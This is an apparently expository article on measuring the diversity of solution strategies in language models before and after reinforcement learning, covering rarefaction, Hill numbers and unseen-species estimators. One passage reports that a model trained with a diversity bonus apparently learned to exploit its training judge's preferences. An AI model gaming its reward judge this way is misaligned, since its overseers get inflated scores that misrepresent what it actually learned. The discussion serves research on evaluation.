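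Yang and colleagues then asked four leading models of early 2026 to solve each problem in as many distinct ways as possible. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-flash matched each solution to a reference family or marked it as novel, and people settled the disagreements. The two AI coders chose the same family for 85.4% of 924 solutions. People also reviewed 261 labels on which the AI coders had agreed, and chose the same label in only 84.7% of cases. They differed from both models on the other 40 or so, so agreement between two AI coders is not proof that a label is right.

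One published example shows the difficulty. GPT-5.4 found the area of a hexagon by cutting it into a central triangle and three side triangles. Both AI coders classified this as "geometric transformation", which is also its label in the final coding. But the reference description of a different family, "geometric decomposition", lists this same kind of cut into four triangles.

The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, produced 184 distinct valid strategies, and the four models together recovered 175 of the 217 human ones. They also produced 50 valid strategies missing from the reference set, which are "novel" only in the sense that none of the collected solutions used them.

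To see how much one round of answers misses, Yang and colleagues ran 20 of the problems twice more. The total rose from 144 strategies to 167 and then 177. This total must count a strategy once for each model that found it, because these problems have only 55 reference strategies. DeepSeek's model recovered 28 of the 55 in the first run, 36 after a second and 38 after a third. Even the best model found only 39 in three runs. Three runs are too few to tell whether the remaining 16 were absent or just rare. The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show what reinforcement learning changed.

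### Choices that change every later number

The studies differ in more than their tools:

| Study | What it counts | Responses included | Labels per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | approaches | correct answers only | one |
| Cheng and colleagues | routes | any with a recognisable method | one |
| Fu and colleagues | embedding clusters | correct answers only | one |
| Yang and colleagues | families based on human solutions | valid solutions only | one for each strategy listed |
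| *rSIM* | reasoning habits | all | several |

Grouping solutions more finely gives higher strategy counts and makes it easier to find something "new" after training. How finely solutions are grouped can vary even within one study. For the problem about 17 and 289, Yang and colleagues list Hensel's lemma and a direct binomial expansion as separate families, although the expansion is essentially how one proves the lemma. For a problem about towers of coloured cubes, they put inclusion–exclusion, which subtracts the forbidden towers from the total, in the same family as adding up three cases. A judge that sorted by mathematical tools might well merge the first pair and split the second. There is no correct level of detail, but it has to be the same for both models, and a conclusion that holds at only one level is fragile.

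An evaluator can count strategies in correct solutions only or in all responses. If only correct solutions count, an old strategy can look new when the model just gets better at executing it, as in the earlier example of induction. If every response counts, the total includes ideas that could never have worked, and a weak model may look inventive because it fails in many different ways. Counting both ways on the same samples would show how much of the difference between models comes from execution.

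Solutions that count as correct can still contain mistakes. Two of the six triangle solutions place the right angle at A instead of B, but their answers are still correct because neither solution uses that claim.

Long responses often try more than one method, so a study must decide whether to give each response one label or several. Cheng and colleagues give one label, for the method behind the final conclusion. If that is unclear, they label the most developed method, and failing that, the first one with any reasoning behind it. Suppose a base model uses three methods in three separate responses, while the trained model tries all three in each response and always finishes with the same one. With one label per response, the count would fall from three to one, although the trained model still uses every method. Allowing several labels would catch this, but longer responses would then tend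 to get more labels just because of their length.

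## Counting strategies in samples of equal size

Once every solution has a strategy label, we can count the different strategies before and after training. Comparing the totals directly is unfair because the trained model gets more answers right, and a larger set of correct solutions usually contains more strategies.

Suppose a model has three strategies for a problem and uses them in 60%, 30% and 10% of its correct solutions, both before and after training. Its accuracy rises from 10% to 60%, so 40 samples contain about 4 correct solutions before training and 24 afterwards. On average, 4 correct solutions include 2.08 distinct strategies and 24 include 2.92, so the count rises even though the model uses its strategies in the same proportions.

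Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues compared raw totals of this kind in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2026). They drew 256 solutions per problem from each model, separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, and grouped solutions whose texts shared enough short character sequences. On AIME 2024, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 4.4 groups of correct solutions per problem. A version trained with reinforcement learning produced 3.3, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced 22.2.

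The model had more correct solutions after reinforcement learning, which should have raised its strategy count, so the fall in that count is more believable than it looks from the raw numbers. The distilled model also had more correct solutions, which makes the rise in its count less believable.

The grouping rule matters even more. For the 7-billion-parameter models on the same benchmark, distillation raised the count from 7.3 to 39.1 when the rule merged solutions at a similarity score of 60, but only from 3.3 to 5.6 when it merged them at 50. Reinforcement learning lowered the count under both rules, from 7.3 to 3.3 at 60 and from 3.3 to 1.4 at 50. The score measures character overlap, which mostly reflects phrasing, so this fall could just mean that the trained model words its solutions more uniformly. Matsutani and colleagues also conclude that distillation teaches strategies the base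 model lacked, but these counts can't establish that.

### Rarefaction

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare a forest where they caught 500 insects with one where they caught 50. They solve it with rarefaction, which estimates how many species they would have found in the first forest if they had caught only 50 insects there.

For strategies, take M correct solutions to one problem, of which n₁ use one strategy, n₂ use another, and so on. Now pick N of them at random, without putting any back. There are C(M, N) possible selections, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. A selection misses strategy i only if all N solutions come from the M − nᵢ that don't use it. There are C(M − nᵢ, N) selections like that, so strategy i appears with probability

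1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)

Adding these probabilities over all the strategies gives the expected number of distinct strategies:

cov@N = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

The formula holds even though the strategies don't appear independently, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. Lee and colleagues use it for their before-and-after comparison. If the M solutions are independent samples from the model, any N picked at random from them are too, so the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the expected number of strategies in N new correct solutions. This assumes that the judge would group a small set of solutions the same way as a large one.

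A programming question in the study by Cheng and colleagues shows the formula at work. The task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least x positions apart. Of 16 responses from the base model, 8 used binary search to find the nearest values in a sorted list, 6 compared pairs with nested loops, and 2 sorted the positions by value. For a random selection of 4 responses, C(16, 4) = 1,820, and the probabilities are:

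- binary search: 1 − 70/1,820 = 0.96
- nested loops: 1 − 210/1,820 = 0.88
- sorted positions: 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45

Four responses therefore show 2.30 routes on average. All 16 responses from the trained model used binary search, so its figure is 1 at every sample size:

| Responses drawn | Routes in the base model's sample | Routes in the trained model's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
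| 2 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.76 | 1 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 1 |

These counts include programs that failed. The running time of nested loops grows with the square of the list's length, so some of those six programs may have been too slow to pass. Some of the apparent loss of variety could come from the model no longer using a bad method.

### Counts before and after training

Lee and colleagues trained two base models from the Qwen2.5 family for 100 steps with GRPO and sampled 64 solutions per problem from each model before and after training. They computed cov@16 on 150 problems. It fell from 2.302 to 1.786 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.956 to 1.761 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

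They repeated the training of the smaller model with three random seeds. The average after GRPO was 1.707, with a standard deviation of 0.091, so variation between training runs is very unlikely to explain the drop. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the drop was smaller, from 2.129 to 1.791. Another 100 steps of training lowered the figure further, to 1.450 by GPT-5.2's count. The result for the larger model is less certain, because its drop of 0.195 comes from a single run and is only about twice the smaller model's standard deviation.

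Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems and compared its solution routes before and after training on 240 questions from six benchmarks. For each question, they used rarefaction to compare the two models at the same number of responses with an identifiable method, at most 16. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (difference −0.58, 95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.38). The interval accounts for the choice of questions, but not for labelling errors or differences between training runs.

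The average fell on all six benchmarks, and most on the programming ones, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Reinforcement learning can evidently narrow the range of methods a model uses, even on kinds of problems that were not in that training.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, matched the number of correct solutions by sampling from each model until it had 32 for a problem, up to 256 attempts. They then had language models label the strategies. Qwen3-4B-Base used 1.86 strategies per problem before GRPO training and 1.74 after. The comparison covers only 27 competition problems, so the difference is about three strategies in total. They give no confidence interval, and a gap this small could easily be chance.

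| Study | Base model | Sample compared | Before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 16 correct solutions | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 correct solutions | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | up to 16 responses, right or wrong | 3.24 | 2.66 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 32 correct solutions | 1.86 | 1.74 |
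| Matsutani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | all correct solutions among 256 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the studies used different problems, sample sizes and definitions of a strategy. Still, every row shows a fall, and the clearest falls come from the two studies with the most problems and equal samples.

### The problems that equal samples leave out

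Comparing models at 16 correct solutions per problem requires at least 16 from each model. Lee and colleagues therefore kept only problems that every version of the 3-billion-parameter model solved in at least 16 of its 64 attempts. Yeo and colleagues started with 123 problems and ended with 27.

The comparison drops problems the base model rarely solves, which are where a new strategy would matter most. If the base model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, correct solutions can be compared only at N = 1, where every model scores 1. These studies therefore support only the conclusion that GRPO makes correct solutions less varied on problems the base model already solves fairly often.

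Cheng and colleagues count wrong answers as well as correct ones, which keeps the hard problems in the analysis but also includes methods that never worked.

Another option is to draw from all responses but count only the strategies that led to a correct answer. Yeo and colleagues did this for all 123 problems, with 32 responses from each of seven models. They pooled the successful strategies of every model and calculated what share of the pool each model produced. The share was 51.6% for GRPO and 62.2% for EAPO, the training method they propose. This measure is useful for comparing how many working strategies a user would get from 32 attempts. But the share also rises when a model gets better at executing strategies it already used, as in the earlier example of induction.

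### Fewer strategies, or less even use of them

Cov@N can fall without the model losing any strategies. Lee and colleagues point out that it depends on both richness, the number of strategies a model has, and evenness, how equally the model spreads its solutions over them. A strategy that becomes rarer will be missing from more samples of 16, even if the model can still use it.

Suppose a base model has three strategies and uses two of them in 6.4% of its correct solutions each. Training halves those shares to about 3.1% and removes nothing:

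| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the three strategies | 87.2%, 6.4%, 6.4% | 93.8%, 3.1%, 3.1% |
| Richness | 3 | 3 |
| cov@16 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| cov@200 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

These invented shares produce almost exactly the fall that Lee and colleagues measured in the 3-billion-parameter model, so that model could have kept every strategy it had. The example doesn't show that it did, and the real averages cover many problems with different numbers of strategies.

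Hill numbers make it possible to look at richness and evenness separately. If the strategies have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hill number of order α is

D = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

A model that uses k strategies equally often has a Hill number of k at every order, so we can read the result as an effective number of strategies. The order controls how much the rare ones count:

- At order 0, every strategy counts equally, and the result is richness.
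- At order 1, where the formula needs a limit, the result is 2 raised to the Shannon entropy in bits.
- At order 2, the result is 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the probability that two random solutions share a strategy.
- At infinite order, only the most common strategy matters, and the result is 1 divided by its share.

In the example above, the order-1 number falls from 1.60 to 1.32 and the order-2 number from 1.30 to 1.13, while the order-0 number stays at 3. Researchers often report the base-2 logarithm of a Hill number instead, which is called a Rényi entropy.

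Rarefaction covers much of the same range. Two solutions give two strategies unless both use the same one, so cov@2 is 2 − Σpᵢ² and carries the same information as the order-2 number. As N grows, cov@N approaches richness. Reporting cov@N at several sample sizes would reveal more than reporting cov@16 alone.

Richness and evenness can move in opposite directions. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds. In texts of 13,000 words, the number of different words fell by 24%, while the order-2 entropy rose by 0.91 bits, so the effective number of words nearly doubled. The model had lost rare words but relied less on the most common ones.

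The choice of measure could decide whether diversity seemed to go up or down. Srivastava varied the temperature at which the model generated its training text. The infinite-order entropy rose once the temperature passed about 0.93, but richness rose only above about 1.04. Between those temperatures, entropy rose while richness fell. Training on text written by people sometimes produced the same split while the model's predictions improved, so the split isn't a reliable sign of damage. This experiment involved no rewards and counted words, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers the richness of strategies.

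Fu and colleagues report several of these measures for strategies. They compared GRPO with VEPO, their own variant of it, on 441 problems from MATH500, using eight correct solutions per problem and averaging over 10,000 random selections:

| | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strategies among eight correct solutions | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Hill number of order 1 | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of the most common strategy | 68% | 61% |

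VEPO's solutions were more varied and more evenly spread than GRPO's. Without figures for the model before training, we can't tell whether GRPO reduced the variety or VEPO increased it.

### Whether training has to narrow the choice

When a model gets several attempts at a problem, it is less likely to solve it if every attempt uses the same strategy. Lee and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model follow prescribed approaches to each problem. The model solved 81.7% of problems at least once when all 16 attempts followed one approach, and 86.2% when the 16 attempts were spread over four approaches.

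GRPO does nothing to protect less common strategies. If seven correct answers in a group solve an equation by factoring and one by completing the square, training reinforces factoring seven times and completing the square once. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this process, in which a model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting point ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. With even a tiny penalty, it keeps the original proportions among the strategies that training favours. How much training narrows the range of strategies may therefore depend on details of the algorithm.

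Lee and colleagues tested three training methods that add a bonus for diversity. One rewards distance between embeddings, and the other two reward differences in wording or equations. Over three seeds at 3 billion parameters, these methods averaged between 1.61 and 1.75 approaches, about the same as plain GRPO and well below the base model's 2.30. At 7 billion parameters, all three did worse than GRPO. The wording bonus made the wording more varied during training, but 81% of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

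A more direct remedy is to reward rare strategies. Lee and colleagues had an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sort the correct solutions in each training group by approach. If n correct solutions in a group used the same approach, each received a bonus of 1/n in one version and 1/√n in another.

If each solution earns a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of solutions in the group that use the same approach, the bonuses for each approach add up to 1, so the group's total equals its number of approaches. With a bonus of 1/√n, the bonuses for each approach add up to √n, so the total also rises when solutions are spread more evenly across approaches. For example, eight solutions split four and four between two approaches earn a total of 4.00, while a split of seven and one earns 3.65.

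Neither version worked, and nor did a smoothed form of 1/√n. The table shows cov@16 according to GPT-5.2, which took no part in training, and according to the judge that awarded the bonuses:

| Model | GPT-5.2's count | Training judge's count |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

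Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the training judge's preferences. The evidence is that GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the training judge for the base model and after plain GRPO, but fewer after training with any of the bonuses. We would expect this reversal if the model had learned to vary its solutions in ways that only the training judge counted as new approaches.

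However, even by the training judge's count, all three versions stayed below the base model and close to plain GRPO. The bonus was therefore too weak to preserve variety, as well as open to exploitation. The experiment covers only one model size, and a stronger judge or a larger bonus might give a different result.

VEPO trains without a judge, giving each correct response an extra push that grows as the response becomes less probable. The push depends on the probability of the whole text, so a long response gets a bigger push than a short one with the same average uncertainty per token, whatever strategy it uses. VEPO therefore encourages rare strategies only indirectly, but it still yielded 0.37 more strategies per problem than GRPO (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50).

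EAPO, the method from Yeo and colleagues, changes how much each token contributes to the update rather than rewarding diversity. The idea came from an experiment in which they restarted Qwen3-4B-Base partway through its own solutions. When the original solution was right, the model reached a right answer again 39% of the time if restarted just before an uncertain passage, and 58% if restarted just before a confident one. When the original was wrong, it reached a right answer 16% of the time from before an uncertain passage and 7% from before a confident one. Successes were therefore harder to repeat when they depended on an uncertain choice, and mistakes were more likely to recur when the model had been confident.

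GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. EAPO multiplies that advantage by a weight that depends on the model's uncertainty at that token, and the weights average 1 over the response. Suppose half the tokens have the highest uncertainty on EAPO's scale and half the lowest. At the standard setting, if the answer is right, the high-uncertainty tokens get a weight of 1.6 and the low-uncertainty tokens get 0.4. If the answer is wrong, the weights are swapped, so the penalty falls mainly on tokens where the model was confident.

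On the 27 problems with 32 correct solutions from every model, EAPO used 2.42 strategies per problem, compared with 1.86 for the base model. Four other variants of reinforcement learning used between 1.85 and 2.10, so none fell more than 0.01 below the base model. If these counts are accurate, reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's correct solutions less varied, even when the reward checks only the final answer. EAPO also couldn't have learned to exploit the strategy judges, because they were used only after training. But the evidence for an increase over the base model is still weak, because the comparison covers only 27 problems, has no confidence intervals and includes no problems that the base model seldom solves.

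## Estimating how many strategies the samples missed

Rarefaction deals only with strategies that appeared in a sample. The dispute over reinforcement learning is largely about the strategies a sample missed, so it would help to estimate how many there are.

Ecologists have the same problem with animals. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya with a table of how often he had caught each species: 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher found a way to answer, and Good and Toulmin later improved on it. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the improved calculation, which alternately adds and subtracts the entries of the table:

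118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) traces the problem's long history outside ecology, including Good and Turing's code-breaking in the Second World War and Efron and Thisted's estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew.

Species caught only once or twice could easily have been missed, so a large number of them suggests that others were missed. A species caught 50 times provides little information about the uncaught ones, because a species that common was very unlikely to be missed.

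Suppose a judge sorts 100 correct solutions by a base model into nine strategies, with these counts:

55, 25, 10, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1

Four strategies are singletons (seen exactly once) and one is a doubleton (seen exactly twice), so f1 = 4 and f2 = 1.

### The chance that the next solution is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next sample shows a strategy not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is f1/n, the number of singletons divided by the sample size, which here is 4/100, or 4%.

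Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula by setting aside one of the 100 solutions and treating it as the next draw after the other 99. Its strategy is new only if it is a singleton, meaning that none of the other 99 uses it. Repeating this for every solution gives 4 new strategies in 100 trials. Each trial follows a sample of 99, so the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the missing mass after 99 solutions, which is slightly higher than after 100. The difference matters only for very small samples. *Forking* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which a sample of one always gives an estimate of 100%.

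The estimate requires no assumption about how many strategies exist or how common they are, but it can be far off. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is at most 5/(n − 2) for any distribution, and they cite a tighter bound of 1/n by Robbins. With n = 100 solutions, the tighter bound still allows a typical error of 10 percentage points.

That is the worst case. If the counts of different strategies varied independently, a common approximation, the typical error would be about √(f1 + 2f2)/n, or 2.4 points for the base sample.

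Suppose the same judge sorts 100 correct solutions from the trained model into four strategies, with counts of 90, 7, 2 and 1. The estimated missing mass is 1%, with a typical error of 1.7 points. The two estimates differ by 3 points, which is also the standard error of the difference, so these samples don't show that the missing mass changed.

Averaging over many problems greatly reduces the error in estimating the missing mass. With 64 correct solutions per problem, Robbins's bound allows a typical error of 12.5 percentage points on each problem. If the errors are independent, the average over 150 problems has a typical error of about 1 point. A study of ordinary size could therefore measure the average missing mass quite well, both before and after training.

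The estimate can be zero even when the samples have missed a fairly common strategy. For the programming question described earlier, all 16 of the trained model's responses in the study by Cheng and colleagues used binary search. There are no singletons, so the estimate is 0%. But a second strategy that the model used 17% of the time would be missing from about one in twenty sets of 16 responses. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which concerns when to stop rerunning a clustering algorithm, warns that a stopping rule based only on this estimate may halt too early. Someone who samples a base model until no singletons remain could also stop too early.

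### A lower bound on the number of strategies

The missing mass could belong to one strategy or a thousand. To estimate the number of strategies, ecologists often use Chao1:

Chao1 = observed strategies + f1² / (2 f2)

For the base sample this is 9 + 16/2 = 17.

The formula is easiest to understand when all strategies are equally common. If each appears λ times on average and its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, then the expected number of singletons is λ times the number of unseen strategies, and the expected number of doubletons is λ/2 times the number of singletons. Eliminating λ gives f1²/(2 f2) for the number unseen.

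Real strategies aren't equally common. Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, show what happens then. Writing f0 for the number of unseen strategies and E for an average over repeated samples, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[f0] × E[f2] ≥ E[f1]² / 2

The expected number of unseen strategies, E[f0], is at least E[f1]²/(2 E[f2]), where f1 and f2 are the numbers of strategies seen exactly once and exactly twice. The two sides are equal only when all strategies are equally common. Very rare strategies add to f0 but hardly change f1 or f2, so the formula can't account for them.

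Chao1 is undefined when there are no doubletons. A bias-corrected version avoids this:

observed strategies + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

It gives 9 + 12/4 = 12 for the base sample. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* notes that the derivation of this version assumes equally common species, which is often false, and describes a hybrid that uses it only when f2 is zero. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse yet another variant, f1²/(2(f2 + 1)), which would give a total of 13. (Chao2, a related formula, works from how many sampling units contain a species.)

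Chao1 depends heavily on chance when f2 is this small. If the judge labeled one more solution from the base model, Chao1 would drop from 17 to 11.25 if that solution repeated one of the four singletons, rise to 22.5 if it showed a new strategy, and become undefined if it repeated the only doubleton.

The Chao1 lower bound can be far below the true number, as it is for Corbet's butterflies. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, print a fuller version of his table, which includes 304 species he never caught. The Chao1 bound for uncaught species is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94, less than a third of the actual number. *Saved in translation?*, a study of medieval literature, still uses Chao1, on the grounds that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

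No formula can estimate the total number of strategies without further assumptions. As Rajaraman and colleagues explain, any number of categories could have probabilities too small for a finite sample to detect. Theorists therefore assume a minimum probability and count only the categories above it. Effective support applies a similar cutoff to strategies.

With such a threshold, Rajaraman and colleagues find that their variant of Chao1 has a smaller worst-case error than counting the observed categories, but this advantage disappears when the sample is much smaller than the possible number of categories. In simulations with up to 10,000 categories, a more elaborate method based on Chebyshev polynomials did better than Chao1 unless all categories were equally common. Ma and Yang propose fitting a distribution of probabilities to the whole table of counts instead.

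### What more samples would show

Corbet asked the narrower question of how many new species he would find in another two years. The equivalent question for strategies is how many new ones would appear in tn further solutions, where n is the size of the first sample and t is the size of the second sample relative to the first.

Suppose a strategy appears λ times on average in the first sample. In the Poisson model, the first sample misses it with probability e^(−λ), and the further solutions include it with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The product of these is the probability that it is a new discovery:

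e^(−λ) × (tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …)

The probability that a strategy appears exactly i times in the first sample is e^(−λ) λⁱ/i!, so every term contains one of these probabilities. Adding up over all strategies turns them into the expected numbers of strategies seen once, twice, three times and so on. Replacing those with the observed numbers gives the Good–Toulmin estimate:

new strategies ≈ t f1 − t² f2 + t³ f3 − t⁴ f4 + …

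Doubling the base sample corresponds to t = 1. The four strategies seen once add 4 to the sum, those seen 2, 4 and 10 times subtract 1 each, and those seen 25 and 55 times add 1 each, so the forecast is 3 new strategies in the next 100 solutions. The same calculation for the trained sample gives 0.

The forecast is noisy. A common strategy adds 1 to the forecast if its count is odd and subtracts 1 if its count is even, which has nothing to do with unseen strategies. If the two largest counts had been 56 and 24, the forecast would have been −1. In the Poisson model, the standard error for the base sample is up to about 3, which is as large as the forecast.

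The formula becomes unreliable when the sample more than doubles. Tripling the sample means setting t = 2, so a strategy seen i times contributes a term of size 2ⁱ. The strategy seen 25 times adds 2²⁵, about 34 million, and the one seen 55 times adds 2⁵⁵, about 36 quadrillion, to a forecast about 200 solutions. The formula is still unbiased in the Poisson model, but only because huge positive and negative errors cancel over repeated samples.

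Cutting the series off at a fixed term doesn't work well either, because the last term kept can dominate. Orlitsky and colleagues instead cut it off at a random term and average over the possible cut-offs, which multiplies each term by the probability that it is kept. The error usually changes sign from one cut-off to the next, so averaging cancels much of it.

One version tosses a fair coin three times and keeps as many terms as there are heads. The first term survives with probability 7/8, the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/8, and later terms never. For the base sample at t = 2, the forecast becomes

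(7/8 × 2 × 4) − (1/2 × 4 × 1) = 5 new strategies

The other two smoothing rules in the paper give 4.1 and 3.0. All three are plausible, and the data can't say which is best.

Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothing gives accurate forecasts only over a range of t proportional to log n, and that no method can do better for every distribution. Squaring n doubles log n, so going from 100 solutions to 10,000 only doubles this range. Forecasts from samples of this size don't extend nearly far enough to cover a strategy that the base model uses once in a billion solutions.

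Their guarantee is also weak for small samples, because it bounds error relative to the number of new solutions, which is the largest number of new strategies that could appear. For 100 solutions and t = 2, their best bound corresponds to an error of about 47 strategies, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so it is little help on a problem with perhaps a dozen strategies.

### How reweighting lowers Chao1

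Chao1 is 17 for the base sample and 4 + 1/2 = 4.5 for the trained sample. Reweighting alone could produce a drop like this, so we can't conclude from it that training eliminated about a dozen strategies.

Suppose both models have the same 13 strategies and use them with these shares:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 55%, 25%, 10%, 4%, 2%, eight at 0.5% | 90%, 7%, 2%, ten at 0.1% |
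| Average number seen in 100 solutions | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Average number missed | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Chao1 calculated from average counts | 11.8 | 5.9 |

The average numbers of strategies seen are close to the nine and four in the invented samples. The Chao1 estimate falls by half even though training removed no strategies. The trained model's ten rare strategies have a combined share of 1%, so a sample of 100 contains about one of them on average and almost never contains the same one twice, which leaves very little evidence that the other nine exist.

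Both Chao1 values are correct as lower bounds, since the true number, 13, is higher than either. But a fall in a lower bound doesn't show that the true number fell. Chao1 depends on evenness as well as richness, much as cov@N does, and GRPO tends to reduce evenness. A much larger sample, such as 5,000 solutions, would solve the problem in this example. Each of the trained model's rare strategies would appear about five times, and Chao1 would be close to 13 for both models.

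Reweighting can also raise Chao1. If training made rare strategies more common, more of them would appear in a sample of 100, and the bound would go up even if the model had learned no new strategies.

### What a few labelling errors do

Suppose the judge wrongly puts three of the 90 solutions in the trained model's largest group into separate groups, perhaps because of unusual notation. The counts become 87, 7, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and Chao1 rises from 4.5 to 15, so three mistakes in 100 solutions almost eliminate the apparent loss of strategies.

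Wrongly merging or splitting the rarest groups has an even larger effect per mistake:

| Sample | f1 | f2 | Chao1 | Bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base sample, labelled correctly | 4 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Two singletons merged | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8.3 |
| The doubleton split in two | 6 | 0 | undefined | 25 |
| Trained sample, labelled correctly | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Three solutions split from the largest group | 4 | 1 | 15 | 10 |

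A single mistake can nearly halve the base model's Chao1 estimate or double its bias-corrected value. The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass is less sensitive, because each false singleton in a sample of 100 adds only one percentage point. But three false singletons still raise the trained model's estimate from 1% to 4%, the same as the base model's.

Three mistakes in 100 would be a good result for the judges described so far. A judge's instructions also affect which mistakes are likely. A judge that merges ambiguous cases, like the one Lee and colleagues used, would hide some true singletons and lower the Chao1 estimate, while one that splits too readily would raise it.

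The judge's error rate may also differ between the two models. If training makes a model's wording more uniform, a judge that sometimes counts differently worded versions of one strategy as separate strategies will create fewer false singletons after training. The Chao1 estimate would then fall even if the strategies and their shares stayed the same.

Microbiologists have a similar problem, because an error in reading a DNA sequence can look like a new species seen once. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* describes two common programs for cleaning such data, only one of which removes singletons (species seen once). If all singletons are removed, Chao1 is useless because it just returns the number of species observed.

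Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, note that rare species carry nearly all the information about undetected ones. They propose estimating the true number of singletons from the species seen two, three and four times, assuming those counts are reliable. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* applies a version of this to insect samples, adjusted because sparse data sometimes gave negative values, and removes the surplus singletons at random. Strategy samples are even sparser. The base sample has one strategy seen twice, none seen three times and one seen four times, which is far too little data for this correction. Checking every singleton by hand would be more practical, since there are usually only a few.

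### Independent draws and fixed labels

All three estimates assume that the solutions are independent draws from one distribution. Repeated sampling with the same model, prompt and decoder settings meets this condition. The correct solutions alone also meet it, but estimates from them cover only strategies that lead to correct answers.

Asking for several distinct strategies in one response, as Yang and colleagues did, breaks the assumption of independent sampling, because each solution depends on the ones before it. A model that follows the instruction avoids repeating itself, which produces far more strategies that appear only once than independent sampling would. Researchers also can't pool solutions to different problems, because strategies are specific to a problem. They have to calculate the estimates separately for each problem, often from only 16 to 64 solutions.

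The estimates also assume that a solution's label doesn't depend on which other solutions are in the sample. Judges that sort solutions in batches may violate this assumption, since they might give the same two solutions different labels in one batch and a single label in another.

Strategies can also overlap. In the triangle problem, the angle bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, so it isn't clear whether they are one strategy or two. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies the case where each category has a neighbourhood of similar ones and the neighbourhoods may overlap. It estimates the probability that the next draw falls in the neighbourhood of some category seen exactly k times, again by leaving out one draw at a time. Yi proves that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is of order √k/n for k up to half the sample size, the same order as when the categories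 are completely separate, so overlap increases the error by at most a constant factor.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only categories seen at least once and requires the neighbourhoods to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Yi refers to separate work by Maurer on the probability that a draw falls outside all the neighbourhoods, which is closer to the question about new strategies. The leave-one-out idea suggests a way to avoid sorting solutions into groups. A judge could compare each solution with all the others and report whether any uses a similar strategy. The share of solutions with no match would estimate the probability that the next solution is unlike anything in the sample. Chao1 has no equally simple substitute, because it needs a definite number of groups.

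### Earlier uses on language models

The largest application so far concerns knowledge rather than reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine language models to name mathematical theorems. They queried each model 30,000 times and requested 20 names per query. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. They then used a smoothed estimate to predict how many more theorems would appear in a further sample 100 times as large.

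The estimated totals changed some of the rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named more distinct theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). More of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely, which the method takes as a sign that others remain unseen.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were close, but the tests went only as far as t = 3, while the published totals use t = 100. Some of those totals are impossible, because the estimate for a category is larger than the estimate for a wider category that contains it:

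| Model | Narrow category | Wider category |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,723 anatomical diseases | 1,276 human diseases |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 515 theorems | 478 mathematical concepts |
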